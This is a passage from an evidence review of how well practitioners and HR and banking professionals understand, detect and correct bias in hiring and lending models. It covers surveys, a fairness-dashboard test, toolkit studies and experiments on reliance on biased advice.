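To compare groups, a team needs to know who belongs to each one, and many teams lack this information. For *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations about this problem. All had either tried to detect bias or knew their company's policies or the law on demographic data. The researchers found them through professional contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches, news articles and referrals. Most worked in the United States, and almost all for technology companies. Four worked in finance and five in hiring.

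Almost all of the practitioners said that getting access to demographic data was a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data usually had age and gender, but the availability of data on race varied widely.

| Setting | Access to data on race, as the interviewees described it |
|---|---|
| US mortgages | The law requires lenders to collect it |
| Other US consumer credit | The law nearly bars lenders from collecting it, so they estimate it |
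| Hiring in the US | Often available, using the categories on a form employers file with the government |
| Health care | Often available, because staff need it for treatment |
| Less regulated services, such as social media | Rarely available |
| Software vendors and outside consultants | Usually very little access to sensitive data of any kind |

US lenders estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address. In its basic form,

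P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 4 to 0.6, which is a probability of about 73%.

Errors in such estimates can hide part of a disparity. If lenders class each applicant as either Black or white, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, then

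measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

where a is the share of people classed as Black who are Black, and b is the share of people classed as white who are Black. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.10, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.5. In practice the errors may well be related to lending, because address affects both the estimate and a person's finances, and the measured gap could then be wrong in either direction.

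Practitioners disagree about whether to make such estimates. Those in finance treated them as normal because their regulator uses the same method. A manager at a hiring company strongly opposed them and did not need them. A data scientist working on automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that their team had built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. Other teams tried to work with figures for whole schools or regions and gave up for lack of time.

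Asking people directly is difficult. Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that few customers answer lenders' optional surveys, and that people distrust a company's reasons for wanting to know their race. Missing answers also prevented the UK's welfare department from testing its benefit advances model for racial disparities.

### Legal caution, deadlines and lack of training

Some companies could collect the data but prefer not to. Andrus and colleagues describe a fear that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it will make a company easier to sue. The European Union's data protection law also places extra restrictions on data about race, and legal teams often refused requests for new data even where the law might have allowed them. Companies may therefore think it safer not to measure disparities, although these still harm applicants.

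In finance, legal caution also means that the people who check a model for bias are not the people who correct it. Practitioners at lenders told Andrus and colleagues that compliance teams test each finished model and send it back if it appears discriminatory. Developers do not see the demographic data, partly so that they can't design a model to pass the test, and they can have difficulty working out what went wrong when a model is sent back. This arrangement also complicates surveys, because a lender's data scientist could truthfully report never having calculated a fairness metric while the compliance team calculates one for every model.

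There is little research on lenders' modelling teams, and four finance interviewees cannot represent the industry. Researchers have studied public-sector developers a little more. Holstein and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Veale and colleagues interviewed people working on models for purposes such as predictive policing and child protection. Holstein and colleagues say this group was experienced in thinking about fairness but new to machine learning, while industry developers knew machine learning but were new to thinking about fairness. If so, the two groups need different training. In the Dutch survey, the 16 respondents from government bodies reported paying the least attention to defining fairness for a project.

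Practitioners repeatedly mentioned deadlines and business targets. Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, delivery dates and missing features. Several people interviewed by Andrus and colleagues had to show that a bias analysis would help meet a business target. If they couldn't, they argued that it would help the company serve its customers better. If that argument also failed, the work could end. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time and without reward.

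Half of the respondents in Altamirano and colleagues' study said their organisation had no training on fairness, and only 15% reported regular training or periodic workshops. More than a third did not follow developments in the field, and no respondent named internal training as a way of keeping up.

In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight tools that build models automatically, so human resources (HR) staff can make a hiring model without a data scientist. Narayanan worked through the tools as a non-expert might and ran them on hiring data, but the thesis does not report what HR staff know. Most of the tools gave few warnings about bias and little help in finding proxy features. When they displayed fairness results, they usually gave a final number without explaining its cause. An HR manager who does not already know that past hiring decisions can be biased is unlikely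 to learn it from these tools.

### What recruiters and other buyers report

Recruiters rarely build the models they use, so what they know depends largely on what vendors tell them. In February 2022, SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 1,688 of its members. About a quarter said their organisation used automation or AI for human resources work. Among those that did, only 40% said their vendor was very transparent about how it protected against bias. Over half had run into difficulties, such as lacking the resources to audit or correct an algorithm. Thirty per cent said the tools improved their ability to reduce bias in hiring, and 46% wanted more information on how to identify it.

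These answers mostly measure confidence and unmet needs. Someone can believe a tool reduces bias without having compared its selection rates for men and women. The figures also predate the widespread use of chatbots in hiring, so they are a poor guide to what recruiters think now.

Polls published by vendors of hiring software deserve even less weight. A vendor has a commercial interest in showing either that recruiters trust AI or that they fear a problem its product solves. It chooses the questions and which results to publish, and may draw its sample from its own customers, who have already decided to buy. A poll that finds most recruiters "concerned about bias" doesn't show whether they know what causes it or have done anything about it.

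### How much weight the answers can bear

Most of the samples are small, and none is a random sample of the people who build or use decision models. Even if the 73 Dutch respondents had been a random sample, the 20% reporting strong or full understanding would be consistent with a true figure of about 13% to 31%. Altamirano and colleagues present their percentages as patterns among respondents, not as estimates for all researchers. Public-health research also differs from hiring and lending, where a model may decide thousands of cases a day and organisations face different laws.

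People who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge about their own sample. They also report that many contacts declined because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets, so the sample may leave out the companies with the most to hide. Ferrara and colleagues offered $3.88 to help attract people with no special interest in fairness, but the payment may also have led some to claim experience they lacked.

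This kind of selection would usually make practice look better than it is, so the low figures for checking and correcting are harder to dismiss. But it could also make practice look worse, because someone who knows the subject well may set a higher standard and rate a group's efforts as "minimal" where a less informed colleague would call them "strong".

People may also give the answer that sounds responsible, especially when a researcher has just explained what that answer is. When one participant confused fairness with accuracy, Boufaied and colleagues gave him a definition and an example of discrimination. His later answers were fuller and better informed, which made the interview more useful, but they partly reflect what he had just learned.

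None of these researchers inspected the models their respondents described. A truthful answer to a loosely worded question can still mislead. For example, Rotterdam's staff could have said they had a bias check for their welfare-fraud model, although nobody had ever run the script.

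## Whether practitioners can detect and correct bias: tests and experiments

A few researchers have run tests rather than only asking practitioners what they know. Some gave HR staff or developers a system to examine and watched how they looked for bias and tried to correct it. Others had people choose job or loan applicants with advice from a biased model, to see whether the model's bias affected their decisions.

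### A dashboard for finding the disadvantaged group

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows people without technical training how a job-matching program treats different groups. They had designed it with HR specialists. For the test, they recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. To take part, the HR employees had to work in hiring or inclusion and correctly answer at least three of five questions about their field.

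The researchers invented the data. Their program suggested vacancies to 10,000 fictitious candidates based on how many of the required skills each candidate had, as a share of the total. The researchers gave women two fewer skills on average and a higher chance of an employment gap, and gave candidates aged 54 and over two fewer skills, so they knew which groups the program would disadvantage. The program used only skills, so changing only a woman's recorded sex would not have got her more suggestions.

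The dashboard used four measures of fairness under everyday names.

| Name on the dashboard | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Group balance | The gap between a group's rate of suggestions and the average rate, a form of demographic parity |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by the rate for the most favoured group, as in the four-fifths rule |
| Consistency | The share of the most similar candidates who got the same result |
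| What-if fairness | The share of candidates whose result would change if they had, for example, a different sex |

It also combined the four measures into one fairness score, with weights that users could change. Its home page displayed the three groups with the most bias.

After a short tutorial, the 70 participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group they thought suffered the most bias. Of these, 42 named a correct group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". Of the remaining 14, only four named the wrong group, and most of the others gave answers that were too vague. People who named a specific group were therefore nearly always right, but Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard shows the worst scores at a glance, so a user can find the group without knowing what the scores mean.

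### How well participants understood the measures

The researchers tested understanding with nine questions worth a total of 12.5 points. Recalling facts accounted for 16% of the points, predicting how the dashboard would behave for 36%, and explaining things in one's own words for 48%. One question asked what would happen to the overall fairness score if a group's balance went from 1.3% to −20%. Two researchers independently graded a tenth of the written answers, and one of them graded the rest once their grades largely agreed.

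The median score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after. Participants had completed the tutorial before the earlier test, so the small gain comes from about 17 minutes of using the dashboard. The gain was statistically significant for job seekers but not for HR employees.

Many participants could recognise a correct definition but not give one. Before the tasks, 40 participants picked the right meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. They then had to explain the term, with the list still in view, and 16 of them scored zero. The measure is easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition it means a group does nearly as well as the most favoured one.

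Questions about the dashboard's combined score carried 72% of the points, and someone could understand demographic parity well without knowing how this dashboard weights it. The low scores therefore do not mean that participants understood only 40% of what they needed to know about fairness. There is also no established test of fairness knowledge to compare the scores with.

Participants also rated their own understanding, but these ratings correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ratings correlated more strongly with familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). Familiarity had only a weak relationship with test scores, and that relationship could be due to chance. An employer that asked for a confident volunteer to check its hiring model might therefore choose someone who had seen the terms before but did not understand them.

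HR employees did no better than job seekers on any of these measures, and those with more years of experience were no more likely to find the disadvantaged group. But with only 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in understanding. Younger people were more likely to find the disadvantaged group, as were people who spent longer on the tasks. Neither test scores nor confidence predicted who would succeed.

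In another task, participants had to identify which other attributes might have influenced the bias. The dashboard had a page for this, with a diagram of how the attributes were related, but only ten participants used it for the task. Even a correct answer would not have shown whether women really had fewer skills or the records understated their skills, and the study didn't test whether participants could find out.

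Participants saw the dashboard once, online, and nothing depended on their answers. Some rushed through the tasks. Real data might be harder to interpret, but HR staff who used such a tool every month might learn more than these participants could in an hour. The study had no comparison group that saw only the raw figures, so it is unclear how much the dashboard helped.

### Developers using fairness toolkits

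Developers can use fairness toolkits, which are free software libraries with ready-made measures of fairness and methods for reducing bias. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners, mostly developers and data scientists, use Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. They built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then spent an hour thinking aloud as they explored the toolkits and tried to apply one.

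Nine of the 11 participants identified sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex and address, but none of these seven considered whether other features might be proxies. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive feature would imply. Five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better.

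One participant, a former teacher, worried that knowing a student's parents were well educated might bias teachers. If such teachers also set the grades, the model's labels would be biased.

The participants had little time and unfamiliar data, which may have encouraged shortcuts. But some said they would also look for a quick solution in their daily work, as did 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about this in an accompanying survey. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the finished models were fairer. The study also describes the toolkits as they were in 2022, so it shows how developers began to use them but does not test current practice.

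In a later experiment, reported in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine-learning practitioners which of three models for detecting toxic comments they would deploy. Participants saw each model's overall accuracy, then its accuracy on comments that mentioned particular groups, and then how its results changed when the researchers replaced one word in a sentence, such as "young" with "gay". The measures they saw affected which model they considered fair. Two teams at a lender could likewise reach different conclusions about the same models if one looked at error rates for each group and the other compared similar applicants. But flagging a comment is a different task from choosing a person, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about hiring or lending.

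### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory adviser

Recruiters and loan officers who use a model may see only its recommendation. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested how they use it.

The researchers first had over 500 members of the public in Germany and Italy do two tasks. In one, participants added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well at each task. The discriminatory models used sex, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out sex and nationality.

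Most of Deng and colleagues' participants also chose this remedy, which does not rule out proxy features. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers first tried AI Fairness 360 but could not get satisfactory results for sex and nationality at the same time.

The main participants were 1,411 HR and banking professionals. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a discriminatory one. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from and that they were free to ignore it. They also warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

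The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones, and did not rate them as less fair. But these professionals followed even the models' strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two applicants at random.

The researchers' own organisation has summarised this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a model that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. Both summaries are correct, because the overseers did not follow the model blindly but also did not use what they knew about it to decide when to trust it.

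### How the advice changed their choices

The professionals already had biases when they decided alone. The regression results imply that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often.

The fair models removed the preference for women but did not change German professionals' bias against Italians. The discriminatory models made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe these models' effect on women inconsistently. Their summary reports a new bias against women, but their detailed analysis describes a weaker preference for women overall, with a bias against women appearing among male professionals. In both accounts, the discriminatory models' advice moved choices toward the models'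 own bias.

Bankers got back an average of 107 to 110 units for every 100 they lent. If they had always followed the advice, they would have got back about 115 with the fair model and 120 with the discriminatory one. They therefore had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory model, and those who did may have known it was biased. The true advantage of following either model may be smaller, because the researchers had trained the models on results from the same applicants.

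In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a recruiter may follow a recommendation they recognise as discriminatory.

The experiment greatly simplified hiring and lending. Participants knew only six broad facts about each applicant and could not ask questions. The models learned from applicants' actual results, whereas many hiring models learn from past hiring decisions. The results show how professionals respond to advice they know to be discriminatory, but not whether they would notice that a model had learned from prejudiced records.

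### People who followed severely biased recommendations

An American experiment found much greater reliance on biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated language model, and the researchers controlled how strongly it favoured one race.

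According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. HR Dive reports that when the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Their choices were slightly less biased than the recommendations, so they corrected only a little of the bias. The equal rates without advice are strong evidence that the recommendations caused the disparity in their choices.

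The researchers also tested whether people would resist the bias if they first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Bias was 13% lower among those who took the test. This was a better result than the European warning produced, but most of the bias remained.

The two experiments may have produced such different results because the American candidates were equally qualified. Participants with no other reason to prefer one candidate may have followed the recommendation. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants could form their own view. They also saw how the model had graded each characteristic, and many trusted their own judgement of interviews more than the model's. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Real hiring includes both situations, since a recruiter may quickly reject unsuitable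 applicants and then have little basis for choosing among the rest.

### Human review as a safeguard

The effect of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires depends on how biased the model is, how biased the reviewer is and how often the reviewer follows the model. If f is the share of choices in which the reviewer lets the model decide, then

men chosen = f × (men the model recommends) + (1 − f) × (men the reviewer would choose alone)

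Every quantity except f is the percentage of the time that a man is chosen over an equally qualified woman. Suppose recruiters choosing alone would pick the man 46% of the time, about the same as in the European experiment. The table shows how often they would pick him with advice from two hypothetical models.

| Model | If recruiters let it decide 10% of choices | If recruiters let it decide 80% of choices |
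|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory, recommends the man 70% of the time | 48% | 65% |
| Fair, recommends the man 50% of the time | 46% | 49% |

Recruiters who mostly ignore a model block most of its bias but gain little from a fair one. Those who mostly follow it benefit more from a fair model but let through more bias from a discriminatory one. Ideally, recruiters would follow fair models and resist discriminatory ones, but Gaudeul and colleagues' participants did not, even when the researchers told them which model they had.

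The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to follow the model whichever applicant it recommends. If reviewers follow it mainly when it agrees with them, a prejudiced reviewer could override fair advice and accept biased advice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers trusted recommendations that matched their own judgement. Their own experiment gives this idea little support, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with advice as without it.

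Some evidence also favours human review. Gaudeul and colleagues cite an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues in which people who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased model, though others did not. Awareness of stereotypes may therefore help some reviewers. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters contacted a higher proportion of women than appeared at the top of the model's list. These recruiters analyse the job advertisement, assess the recommendations and search for further candidates themselves, which Kaya and Bogers argue fits the conditions for effective oversight. Participants in the experiments could consider only the candidates the researchers showed them.

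Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to see bias in individual cases. When two candidates are equally qualified, recommending either one is reasonable, so discrimination shows only in the pattern across many decisions. Suppose a model recommends the white candidate in 60% of choices between an equally qualified white and Black candidate. A reviewer would need to examine about 200 of these choices to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 50%. A recruiter who fills a few vacancies a year will never see that many, but a large employer could find them in its records.

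The EU Policy Lab therefore recommends monitoring the decisions people make with a model, as well as testing the model itself, and giving reviewers guidelines on when to override it. Monitoring would also reveal bias that reviewers add to a fair model's advice. But to monitor decisions, the employer would need to know applicants' race or sex, and someone would have to interpret the results. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that fairness dashboards ask users short questions as they work, such as whether a worse group balance would raise or lower the overall score, and explain any wrong answers. They have not yet tested whether this would help people find or correct bias.
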